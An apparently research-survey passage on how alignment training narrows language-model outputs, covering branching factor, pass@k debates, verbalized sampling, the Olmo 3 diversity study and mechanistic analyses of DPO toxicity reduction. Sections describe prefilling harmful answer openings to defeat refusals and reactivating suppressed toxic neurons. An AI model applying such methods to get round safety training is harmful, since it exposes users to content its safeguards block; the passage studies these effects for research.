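Rankings hide sharpening and KL divergence does not say which of two distributions is narrower. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure narrowness directly with what they call the branching factor. It starts from entropy, which is zero if a model always gives the same response and grows as probability spreads over more of them. If H is the entropy of the responses to a prompt and N is their length in tokens, the branching factor is

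B = exp(H / N)

A model that chose among four equally likely tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 4. For real models, the branching factor is the effective number of plausible next tokens, averaged across steps. Because the options multiply with each token, halving the branching factor at each of ten steps cuts the effective number of continuations by a factor of about a thousand.

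For each prompt, Yang and colleagues drew 50 responses from base and aligned Llama models, on tasks that included exam questions, news and story writing. Alignment training lowered the branching factor two- to fivefold overall. The drop was steepest at the start of responses, where the branching factor could fall from about 12 to 1.2. At 1.2, a model has hardly any choice of next token, which explains why changing the sampling settings has so little effect on aligned models. On science and mathematics questions, moving from the standard sampling setting to the loosest one reduced the Llama-3-70B base model's accuracy by 19% and the aligned version's by 3%.

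The training stage that most reduced the branching factor for stories varied by model. In OLMo-2 7B, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B version, DPO reduced it more than supervised fine-tuning did (25.6% against 14.9%). In a third, unrelated set of checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning reduced it from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO then reduced it to 2.17.

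The branching factor also falls over the course of a response, and alignment does not cause this decline. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued writing. This happened in both base and aligned models, so the decline seems to come from conditioning on the model's own growing text. This complicates how to interpret the findings of Lin and colleagues and Qi and colleagues that differences between base and aligned models fade later in a response. The models may converge partly because both become more certain of the next token as the text grows, which leaves less room for their predictions to differ.

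Yang and colleagues tested whether a base model already contains the narrow paths that an aligned model follows. The Llama-3-70B base model wrote responses, and a much smaller aligned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, supplied a single word whenever the base model had low confidence in its next token. Most of these interventions came near the beginning of a response, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. The small model probably contributed little knowledge, so a few words in an assistant's style appear to be enough to put a base model on a narrow path.

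The result supports reweighting, but the branching factor measures only how many options a model has left, not which ones. The nudged base model and the aligned 70B model could each be confined to a few responses and have none in common.

### Lost variety and lost content

Responses can become less varied without losing information. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked what the missing responses had contained. They sampled answers from Llama-2-7B and its chat version to 434 questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended questions from online forums. As expected, the chat model's answers resembled each other more. On the disputed topics, average vocabulary overlap between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model, while answer length rose from 37 words to 412.

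The researchers then looked for useful information that only the base model had given. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model answer was and how far the chat model's answer covered it. The chat model's answer tended to cover the helpful base-model answers, and the content it missed came mostly from unhelpful ones. On the disputed questions, the base model mostly answered either yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides. Lake and colleagues conclude that quality control and the merging of several answers into one explain most of the apparent loss of diversity. In their terms, alignment trades distributional pluralism, in which different samples give different views, for Overton pluralism, in which one response covers the range of reasonable views.

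For these questions, the content of the base model's useful answers survived, but the distribution of answers did not. This conclusion can't extend to everything a model writes. Merging can't explain why the Olmo 3 assistants write fewer different stories than their base model, because one story can't be several stories at once in the way that one essay can report two opinions. A base model's flat "no" is also a behavior, and a model that always replies that there are arguments on both sides has stopped producing it, even if its replies include the arguments for "no".

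Lake and colleagues also asked whether aligned models give answers that base models can't. They prompted the base model with questions and answers from the chat model, plus a short summary of the answer it should imitate. On the forum questions, the vocabulary overlap between the base model's answers and the chat model's was 0.33, almost the same as the 0.34 between two of the chat model's own answers. On the disputed topics, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

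The near-equality shows less than it seems to. The summary supplied the content of the answer, so the test mainly shows that a base model can write up given content as an assistant would. The comparison also favored the base model, because the researchers scored it on the closest of five samples but scored the chat model on the average similarity between its answers. Both were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and the results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that imitation is harder when the aligned model is more capable.

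### The pass@k dispute

Mathematics and programming allow a stricter comparison, because a program can check the answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) uses such problems to test whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards adds reasoning ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. It reports pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at every k. A model that solves each problem in 2% of attempts scores 2% at k = 1 but about 92% at k = 128.

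The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. The same crossover appeared in programming, where lucky guesses almost never pass the tests. In mathematics, a wrong argument can end in the right number, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model had at least one for 23 of its 25.

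Yue and colleagues infer that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. For comparison, they tested a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, and it scored higher than its base model at every k.

Their data show that training added few or no newly solvable problems and left the model unable to solve some that the base model could. The second finding matters more for the survival of base-model behaviors. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's helped only slightly. The lost solutions were therefore too rare to be usable and hard to restore by raising the temperature, although some may have kept a very small probability.

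Several replies dispute the first finding. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and argues that training improves reasoning by this measure. Yue and colleagues checked for guessing on only a small set of problems, so it may matter more elsewhere, but they found no sign that the base model relied on it more than the trained one.

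A stronger objection is that a total can hide changes in both directions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. A noticeable fraction of the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable, so pass@256 fell. Some of these changes would occur without any training. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, it will still fail all 256 attempts about 37% of the time. In the same paper, restricting the updates to problems that were initially very hard raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which is harder to explain by chance.

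The losses also seem to be concentrated in certain problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training does the most harm on problems the base model rarely solves. Training samples only a few attempts per problem, and if none is correct, the updates can reinforce wrong answers and make the correct solution less likely. To prevent this, the paper tests keeping the model close to its base distribution on those problems only.

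The effect of reinforcement learning can depend on what a model has already learned. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning had the effect Yue and colleagues describe, but applying it directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper proposes that the fine-tuned model had little left to discover because it had already seen correct solutions to the same questions. This alone can't explain Yue and colleagues' result, because they also trained directly from base models in mathematics. In addition, 32 attempts are too few to show that the gain would persist at 256.

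Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether training can combine skills that a model has only separately. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models to combine given numbers to reach a target, and the models then solved problems with more numbers and with unfamiliar expression structures. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise argues that practice on solvable steps can build complex solutions the base model lacked. By contrast, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately almost always failed when a problem needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) may explain part of the conflict. Its models learned to chain three to five subproblems only if their earlier supervised data had included chains of two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning did not improve the models, even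 though they could solve each subproblem.

A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the emerging view as conditional: training sharpens what a base model already does well and may unlock new behavior near the edge of its competence. The evidence fits this view better than it fits a strict bound, since the experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues with a made-up grammar is a counterexample to the bound. For the models Yue and colleagues tested, though, most of the gain came from making existing solutions more frequent, which led the models to lose some rarer ones.

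### When nearly equal tokens make different responses

Yue and colleagues also argued from perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability per token, that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model. For two competition problems, they measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model. These solutions were about as predictable as the base model's own more likely ones, so they concluded that the base model was highly likely to produce them.

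Perplexity, however, averages over all tokens, so it may barely change when the base model gives a few tokens a very low probability. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and the base model gives ten of them a probability of one in a thousand each. The perplexity is only about 7% higher than if those ten tokens were certain, but the probability of the whole solution is lower by a factor of 10^30. The base model would practically never write that solution, though it might still solve the problem in another way, which pass@k would detect.

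Real models do differ in this concentrated way. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the Qwen2.5-32B base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. Next-token probabilities were almost the same as the base model's at more than 98% of token positions in one version and more than 83% in the other. Even where the probabilities differed substantially, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. By the standards of Lin and colleagues, these models are very similar. Yet on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model was right about 8% of the time and the trained versions about 25% and 45%.

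The team then let one model write and had the other choose the token wherever their probabilities diverged. When the weaker of the two trained models chose fewer than 4% of the tokens in the base model's solutions, accuracy rose from 8% to 25%. In the reverse experiment, the base model chose about 5% of the tokens in the trained model's solutions, fewer than 30 per response, and accuracy fell back to 8%. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable, and a human reader might have considered many of them interchangeable with the originals.

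These experiments give some support to reweighting, because the base model could produce most of each solution and had usually ranked the better token highly. They also show why a high rate of agreement is a poor measure of how much behavior survives. A behavior that depends on thirty choices in a row can disappear from a model's responses even if each choice remains plausible.

Identical responses would not show that two models produce them in the same way. For instance, a base model prompted with URIAL imitates the examples in its prompt, whereas an aligned model needs no examples. For this reason, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines models' internals. It concludes that, in arithmetic, reinforcement learning changed the final output distribution but left the internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged.

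## Sampling an aligned model differently

The comparisons so far used aligned models in the ordinary way. Researchers can also change the opening of a response, the sampling temperature or the request. Because the weights stay the same, any behavior that appears must come from what the model already contained or from the new text it was given. The main difficulty with such experiments is telling these two sources apart.

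### Supplying the opening

Prefilling fixes the first words of a response and lets the model continue. Qi and colleagues tried it on aligned models from 2023 and 2024, using the harmful instructions and answers from their comparison of token probabilities. The models almost never responded harmfully without a prefill, but the share of harmful continuations rose quickly to over 50% as the researchers supplied more of each harmful answer.

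One proposed explanation is that aligned models get little training on how to behave in the middle of a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever generates a harmful opening, so the reward model has few chances to penalize what would follow.

Language models tend to stay consistent with the text so far, which may explain the curve even though it looks like the base distribution returning. Even base models mostly stopped giving harmful responses when Qi and colleagues supplied the opening words of a refusal. If a few words can move a base model that far toward refusal, a similarly large shift away from refusal is not surprising in an aligned model.

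The two explanations overlap, because models learn this consistency in pretraining. An aligned model that continues a harmful answer is using a base-model habit as well as base-model knowledge. A more useful question is how much alignment training still matters once the opening is fixed. One could measure this by giving the base and aligned models the same harmful openings and comparing how often each continues. Equal rates would mean that alignment training had no effect on compliance beyond the opening, and any gap would measure its effect later in the answer. Qi and colleagues report the curve only for aligned models, so their results do not provide this comparison. They find that the two models' predictions differ little at late tokens, which suggests a small gap, but small differences at many tokens can add up.

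Results with short openings are also better evidence that base-model behaviors survive than results with long ones. A few opening words contain almost none of the answer, so the model must supply the substance itself, whereas a long opening includes part of an answer already written by another model. Qi and colleagues reduced the effect by training on responses that start badly and then recover, so it is not a fixed property of aligned models.

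### Raising the temperature

If alignment training mostly sharpens the base distribution, a higher temperature should bring back some of what was lost. The theory already gives one reason to doubt this, because temperature flattens the probabilities of single tokens, not of whole responses. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) give another reason in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*. They use precision and recall to compare a model with a reference distribution, such as human-written stories. Precision is the share of the model's outputs that are plausible under the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the model covers. Random strings of words are very diverse but have almost no recall.

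They prove an upper limit on recall at temperature t:

recall ≤ (S / V^L) · exp(ZL/t) / λ

Here L is the length of a response in tokens, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and S is the number of acceptable responses of that length. Z is the largest gap between the raw scores the model gives any two tokens. The constant λ sets how much of a response's reference probability the model must give it for the response to count as fully covered. As t rises, the exponential shrinks toward 1, and the limit falls toward the share of all possible token strings that are acceptable, divided by λ. That share is tiny. For story writing, Verine and colleagues estimated that about 4% of the vocabulary accounts for 90% of the probability at a typical step. If only those tokens were acceptable, a random string of ten tokens would have about one chance in 100 trillion of being acceptable.

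Errors add up long before the temperature reaches that extreme. Suppose a model gives unacceptable tokens 1% of its probability at each step, and a higher temperature raises this to 3%. The chance of generating 100 tokens without an unacceptable one falls from 37% to 5%. Flattening the distribution helps only if the gain in coverage outweighs this loss. Verine and colleagues analyze an artificial model that underrates some good tokens at one position and gives some probability to bad tokens at another. Under mild conditions, raising the temperature can increase the model's recall at first, but eventually reduces it below its starting value.

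Recall followed this pattern in a small model trained to write multiplication problems, rising and then dropping to zero. On harder tasks, recall showed little or no initial rise. These tasks included programming problems for instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models, where recall meant the gain in problems solved from 100 attempts instead of one. Verine and colleagues had more success when they changed the training loss to reward coverage. One such loss raised a small story-writing model's recall from 8.9 to 12.6, while its precision stayed at about 81.

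These results provide little evidence about whether alignment training erases anything. They compare outputs with human text or correct programs, not with a base model's output, and the argument about accumulating errors applies to base models too. A model that kept every base-model behavior at low probability could still fail this test, because a temperature high enough to make those behaviors common would also fill its responses with mistakes. Failure to restore the base model's range by raising the temperature is therefore weak evidence of erasure, although success would be good evidence of survival. Qi and colleagues do report that varying the sampling weakens refusals.

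### The chat template

Assistants usually receive a request inside a chat template, a fixed layout with markers for the user's turn and the assistant's turn. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five instruction-tuned models with the template and with the bare request. It measured variety as the average distance between pairs of response embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. For open-ended requests such as book recommendations, it also measured how evenly the answers spread over topics or titles. Across the five models and nine tasks, the bare request gave more variety in 41 of 45 comparisons. When one model was asked for random news 1,024 times, the bare request produced headlines about sports, health, politics and other subjects, while the template produced mostly science news.

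Higher temperatures increased variety both with and without the template, but much less with it. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones helped only modestly, and plain labels for the two speakers still reduced variety, so the specific markers were not the main cause. Telling a model to be creative had mixed results. It raised the diversity score for one set of short stories from 0.20 to 0.23, still below the 0.38 for the bare request, and made book recommendations less varied.

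The same weights produced more variety when the layout changed, so fine-tuning probably did not erase the other responses. Another experiment in the study supports this reading. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with the template, then ran six benchmarks with and without it. On all six, the model scored closer to its base model without the template, though on one the difference was only a tenth of a percentage point. Its score on grade-school mathematics was 39% with the template and 24% without, against 26% for the base model. On a test of following precise instructions, the figures were 31%, 16% and 18%. Removing the template thus seems to have brought back the base model's weaknesses along with variety, as one would expect if fine-tuning had tied the new behavior to a particular context.

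A model can, however, learn to follow instructions while losing less variety. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on the same data, with no template in either training or prompting. It followed instructions about as well as the templated model, and its output was more varied on eight of the nine tasks, though only slightly on two of the three story tasks.

The study does not compare the variety of these responses with the base model's, so it cannot show how much of the original range returned. Some of the extra variety may also have little use. When a reward model picked the best of several responses to general questions, the templated responses won more often at every sample count tested.

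### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling changes the request, for example by asking for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to whatever it is asked. It therefore gives a stock joke when asked for one joke, but should give a varied list that resembles what it saw in pretraining when asked for a distribution.

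They tested the method on commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and on open models such as Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1. In creative writing, it made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as smaller ones. Combining the method with a higher temperature further improved the balance of diversity and quality in the two models they tried it on.

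The 66.8% figure for retained base-model diversity comes from one model and one task. Zhang and colleagues had checkpoints of Tulu 3 70B continue poems and compared them with Tulu's base model, Llama 3.1 70B. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Verbalized sampling kept it at about 30% through the later stages. After DPO, the aligned model had 66.8% of the base model's diversity with verbalized sampling and 23.8% without it, so the method recovered about 56% of the lost diversity.

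Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers at once. When a model writes a list, its earlier answers are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. Zhang and colleagues also tested lists without probabilities. They had people rate the diversity of pairs of responses from 1 to 4.

| Task | One response per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
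| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list produced nearly all the gain for jokes, but most of the gain for poems and stories came only when the request also mentioned probabilities.

The test with US states compares particular answers rather than overall variety. The average probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet stated had a KL divergence of 0.12 from the frequencies in the RedPajama corpus. If that figure uses natural logarithms, it is roughly the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 73% of the time.

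In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues counted the models' answers instead of relying on stated probabilities. They asked 40 questions with many correct answers and collected 100 answers to each in lists of 20. Averaged across models, these answers covered more of the correct options than answers to direct requests did, and their frequencies were closer to those in the corpus. But if no list contains repeats, no answer can make up more than 5% of the total, so the format forces some of the spread regardless of the model's own probabilities.

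### Diversity loss in the Olmo 3 models

The study of Olmo 3 by Karouzos and colleagues reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about changes at the time of use. It covers 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model, which belong to three lineages with the same base model:

- The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by two other reasoning models, and DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
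- The Instruct models answer directly. Their fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and the same two stages followed.
- The RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, in six variants with different rewards or training lengths.

The researchers drew 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured diversity as the average distance between the responses' embeddings. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

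| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two assistants lost their diversity at different stages but ended at about the same level. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference in timing to the training data. Examples from only two models narrowed the Think lineage immediately and left little diversity for DPO to remove, while the Instruct lineage still had some for DPO to reduce. The models lost variety in meaning rather than wording. On story prompts, the Think model used a much wider range of words and phrases than the base model, but its stories were far more alike. The Think lineage lost the most diversity, nearly 80%, on questions about contested values and common misconceptions.

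The 93% for RL-Zero suggests that reinforcement learning need not narrow a model much, even without a KL penalty. But a training run that barely changes a model will preserve most of its behaviors, and most of these models had also changed little in other ways. They solved 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. A judging model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

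Longer training on programming changed one variant a great deal, raising its score on the HumanEval programming test from the base model's 1.6% to 66.5%. Its responses to the test were still as varied overall as the base model's, but its correct solutions were less varied than the base model's few correct ones.

Some of the diversity the assistants lost came from mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all responses and then among only the correct ones. Any fall among the correct responses is real narrowing, and the rest reflects the removal of errors. Real narrowing accounted for more than 80% of the fall on the instruction-following test, more than half in mathematics, and less than 10% on HumanEval. Lake and colleagues' finding that alignment mostly removes unhelpful content may therefore hold for some tasks and not others.

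Even the base model's correct answers were fairly uniform, with about 1.7 effectively different solutions per problem on grade-school mathematics, against 1.3 for the Think model. Its wrong answers differed from one another, so taking the most common of its 16 answers to each problem raised its accuracy from 56% to 80%. The same procedure raised the Think model's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, partly because it was already at 93%.

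To test whether reasoning first was narrowing the answers, Karouzos and colleagues started each Think response with an empty reasoning block, so that the model answered directly. Their detailed results indicate that, for most tasks, this did not restore diversity. On story prompts, the finished Think model's diversity score rose only from 0.20 to 0.25, compared with 0.54 for the base model, and on questions about contested values it hardly changed.

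Summarization is an exception. On summaries of Reddit posts, suppressing the reasoning doubled the finished model's score from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The score rose from 0.09 to 0.22 on one set of news articles, where the base model scored 0.28, and from 0.09 to 0.17 on another, where the base model scored 0.45. But the summaries also got worse. In the Reddit task, the judging model preferred them to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38%, and even the base model's summaries did better. So some of the restored variety was probably error.

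### Can changes at the time of use restore diversity?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompting can recover much of a base model's diversity, while Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot fix the loss of diversity alone. The results conflict less than the conclusions do. Zhang and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model for their base-model comparison, ten times the size of the Olmo models, and found that larger models gained more from their method. Both groups measured distances between embeddings, but they used different embedding models and different tasks, so the 66.8% in one study and the 38% in the other are not directly comparable.

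How the two studies drew samples matters more. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 independent responses, so their measure reflects the output distribution for the ordinary request. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 poems in lists of five, which measures how varied a set of poems the model can write when asked for several at once. A model could put 99% of its probability on one joke when asked for a joke, and still list five different jokes when asked for five. The same model would then look collapsed in the first study and diverse in the second.

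Karouzos and colleagues also base their conclusion on a single change of format. They varied the temperature only for the base model, to check that their chosen setting did not explain the gap, and did not ask the models for lists or probabilities. Their results support the narrower claim that, for most tasks, the loss of variety does not depend on written-out reasoning. The results with chat templates and verbalized sampling show that, at least in other models, changing the request or its layout restores some variety.

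Applying verbalized sampling to the Olmo 3 checkpoints would remove most of these differences and allow a comparison with the base model's actual responses.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Verbalized sampling may work because a model can describe a distribution that it no longer samples from. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) examines this gap in simulated surveys. Some researchers ask a language model to answer a survey as many different people, and treat each answer as a random draw from the opinions of similar people. Jang and colleagues find that instruction-tuned models tend to repeat a single answer. In every model family where they could make the comparison, the tuned model was worse at sampling than its own base model. The gap grew with each stage of training and with the size of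 the change to the weights, but further pretraining on ordinary text did not affect it.

The same models could accurately describe the distribution of answers when asked in a single request. Against real survey data, these descriptions had less than half the error of the combined answers of simulated people. Jang and colleagues conclude that the knowledge survives although the model does not act on it. The comparison with base models makes this stronger evidence about alignment training than a test of tuned models alone, because a tuned model might fail at a task its base model also could not do.

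Results from a smaller model show that the description cannot always be trusted. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct what distribution to draw from and compared its answers with that target. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 68%. It still identified the distribution's type and parameters for at least 90% of the targets in five of the six families tested.

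Their error measure runs from 0 to 1 and allows for the chance variation that even a perfect sampler would show. The model's median error was 0.589 on types of distribution held out for testing. Verbalized sampling reduced it only to 0.518, because the probabilities the model wrote down were about as wrong as its draws. Adjusting the temperature did only slightly better, at 0.478, even though the researchers used the right answer to choose the best setting for each target. Larger untrained models sampled no better when asked directly.

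Arabi and colleagues usually gave the model the probabilities in the prompt, so its ability to name the distribution partly reflects reading the prompt rather than recalling the distribution from memory. Because they did not test the base model on this task, their result does not show that alignment training caused the failure. They did find that asking for probabilities can fail in a small model, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the method helps larger models more.

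When a model's description of the possible answers is accurate, software can sample from it by picking one of the listed answers at random. Zhang and colleagues did this to simulate people deciding whether to donate to charity. At each turn, the model proposed several replies and the program picked one, either with equal chances or according to the model's stated probabilities. This brought the simulated donations closer to those of real people than direct requests did. Because the program made the random choice, the varied results do not show that the model had regained the base model's way of choosing.

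A model could also give an accurate description without retaining the base model's output distribution or the mechanism that produced its varied answers. It could estimate how often people mention each US state from what it knows about the states' size and fame, and estimate survey answers from what it has read about public opinion.

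## What changes inside the model

Researchers can examine the internal computation of open models to check whether the parts that produce a base-model behavior remain after alignment training, and whether the aligned model's new behavior uses old parts or new ones.

### Activations, directions and features

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers for that token, called activations. In GPT-2 medium, a small base model that OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 1,024 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in 1,024-dimensional space.

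Concepts often correspond to directions in this space. To find a direction for toxicity, researchers can average the activations on toxic text, do the same for harmless text, and subtract one average from the other. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

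A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a dictionary of many thousands of directions, called features. It rewrites each set of a model's activations as a sum of a few features. Many features match a recognizable concept, such as Python code. If a dictionary learned from a base model also describes the aligned model's activations well, the two models probably share most of their concepts.

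### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced toxicity through alignment training. They trained a probe on 561,808 online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Then they looked for the parts of GPT-2 medium that push its activations in the probe's direction.

Each of the model's 24 layers has 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has two vectors. The better the first vector matches the current activations, the more of the second vector the neuron adds to them. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 neurons whose second vectors were closest to the toxic direction. The most toxic of these vectors raised the probability of swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199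 prompts known to draw out extremely toxic text.

They then built 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuation normally and the rejected one while steered by the toxicity probe. DPO converged after about 6,000 pairs and lowered the toxicity score to 0.208, but made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Alignment training hardly changed the weights. Every parameter vector, including those that promote toxic words, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its value before the training. But the toxic neurons activated less, because small changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the activations, which Lee and colleagues call an offset. The shifted activations matched the toxic neurons' triggers less closely.

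In GPT-2, most inactive neurons still add a tiny negative multiple of their second vector. DPO shifted many of these vectors slightly in the direction opposite to the offset, and the negative multiples reversed those shifts, producing the offset. Thousands of neurons each contributed a little, so no single one had to change much.

When Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic neurons easier to trigger, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, almost exactly its level before DPO. They conclude that DPO bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it. The experiment shows that the toxic vectors still work. It is weaker evidence that the original behavior came back, because making those neurons easier to trigger might make any version of GPT-2 more toxic. Applying the same change to the original model would show how much toxicity the change adds on its own.

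In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether lower activation of toxic neurons explains the drop in toxicity. They repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. Then, in the pre-DPO version of each model, they changed only the 256 most toxic neurons, setting them to their average activations after DPO. If those neurons were responsible, this should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did. The table gives the toxicity scores, which come from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used.

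| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons adjusted | Four neuron groups adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium and as little as 2.5% in the other models. The rest came from slight shifts across the whole network. Between 52% and 58% of neurons pushed less in the toxic direction after training, while the others pushed more. These effects partly canceled, leaving a net reduction. Yang, Sondej and colleagues sorted the neurons that pushed less into four groups by whether their vectors point toward or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. Adjusting all four groups reproduced most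 or all of DPO's effect.

That success is not surprising, since the four groups together contain every neuron whose change reduced toxicity, more than half of the total. The failure of the 256 neurons is more informative because it rules out the idea that DPO mainly switches off a small toxic circuit. The earlier explanation is still correct that the weights barely change and the toxic vectors stay in place. Yang, Sondej and colleagues infer that harmful capabilities are only "thinly masked" and that a small disturbance almost anywhere might bring them back. Their experiments do not test this, and a change spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons could just as well be hard to undo by accident.

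### What aligned models inherit

Toxic writing is a base-model behavior that training suppressed. Researchers can also start from the aligned model and ask how many of its internal mechanisms were already in the base model.

Factual knowledge changes least. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave base and aligned models true and false statements about facts such as which country a city is in. They copied activations from runs on true statements into runs on false ones to locate where each model uses the relevant fact. In Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting maps for the base and aligned models correlated at 0.98 or higher. Activations copied from the base model nearly always worked in the aligned model, but those copied the other way often failed, so training had added new ways of representing facts while leaving the old ones usable.

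The base models' internal distinction between true and false carried over to the aligned models. A probe trained on the base model used the aligned model's activations to classify statements as true or false, and its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of a probe trained on the aligned model. Adding the base model's truth direction flipped the aligned model's verdicts about as effectively as adding the aligned model's own direction.

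Du and colleagues had less success explaining why aligned models are more confident, a question that bears on mode collapse. They examined entropy neurons, which sharpen or flatten the next-token probabilities much as a temperature setting does. These neurons were largely the same before and after alignment training and had similar properties, so they do not explain the change in confidence.

Part of the assistant character seems to predate alignment training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction associated with that character in the aligned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. When researchers added this direction to the base models and had them complete sentences about their job or personality, the completions tended to sound like helpful people. The direction's association with being an AI came from alignment training.

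Base models refuse some harmful requests even when nobody supplies the opening words of the refusal. In tests from 2024, three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Two of them, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, often worded their refusals much as a chatbot would. Adding the chat model's refusal direction made the base models refuse more, which suggests they could already respond to it before alignment training.

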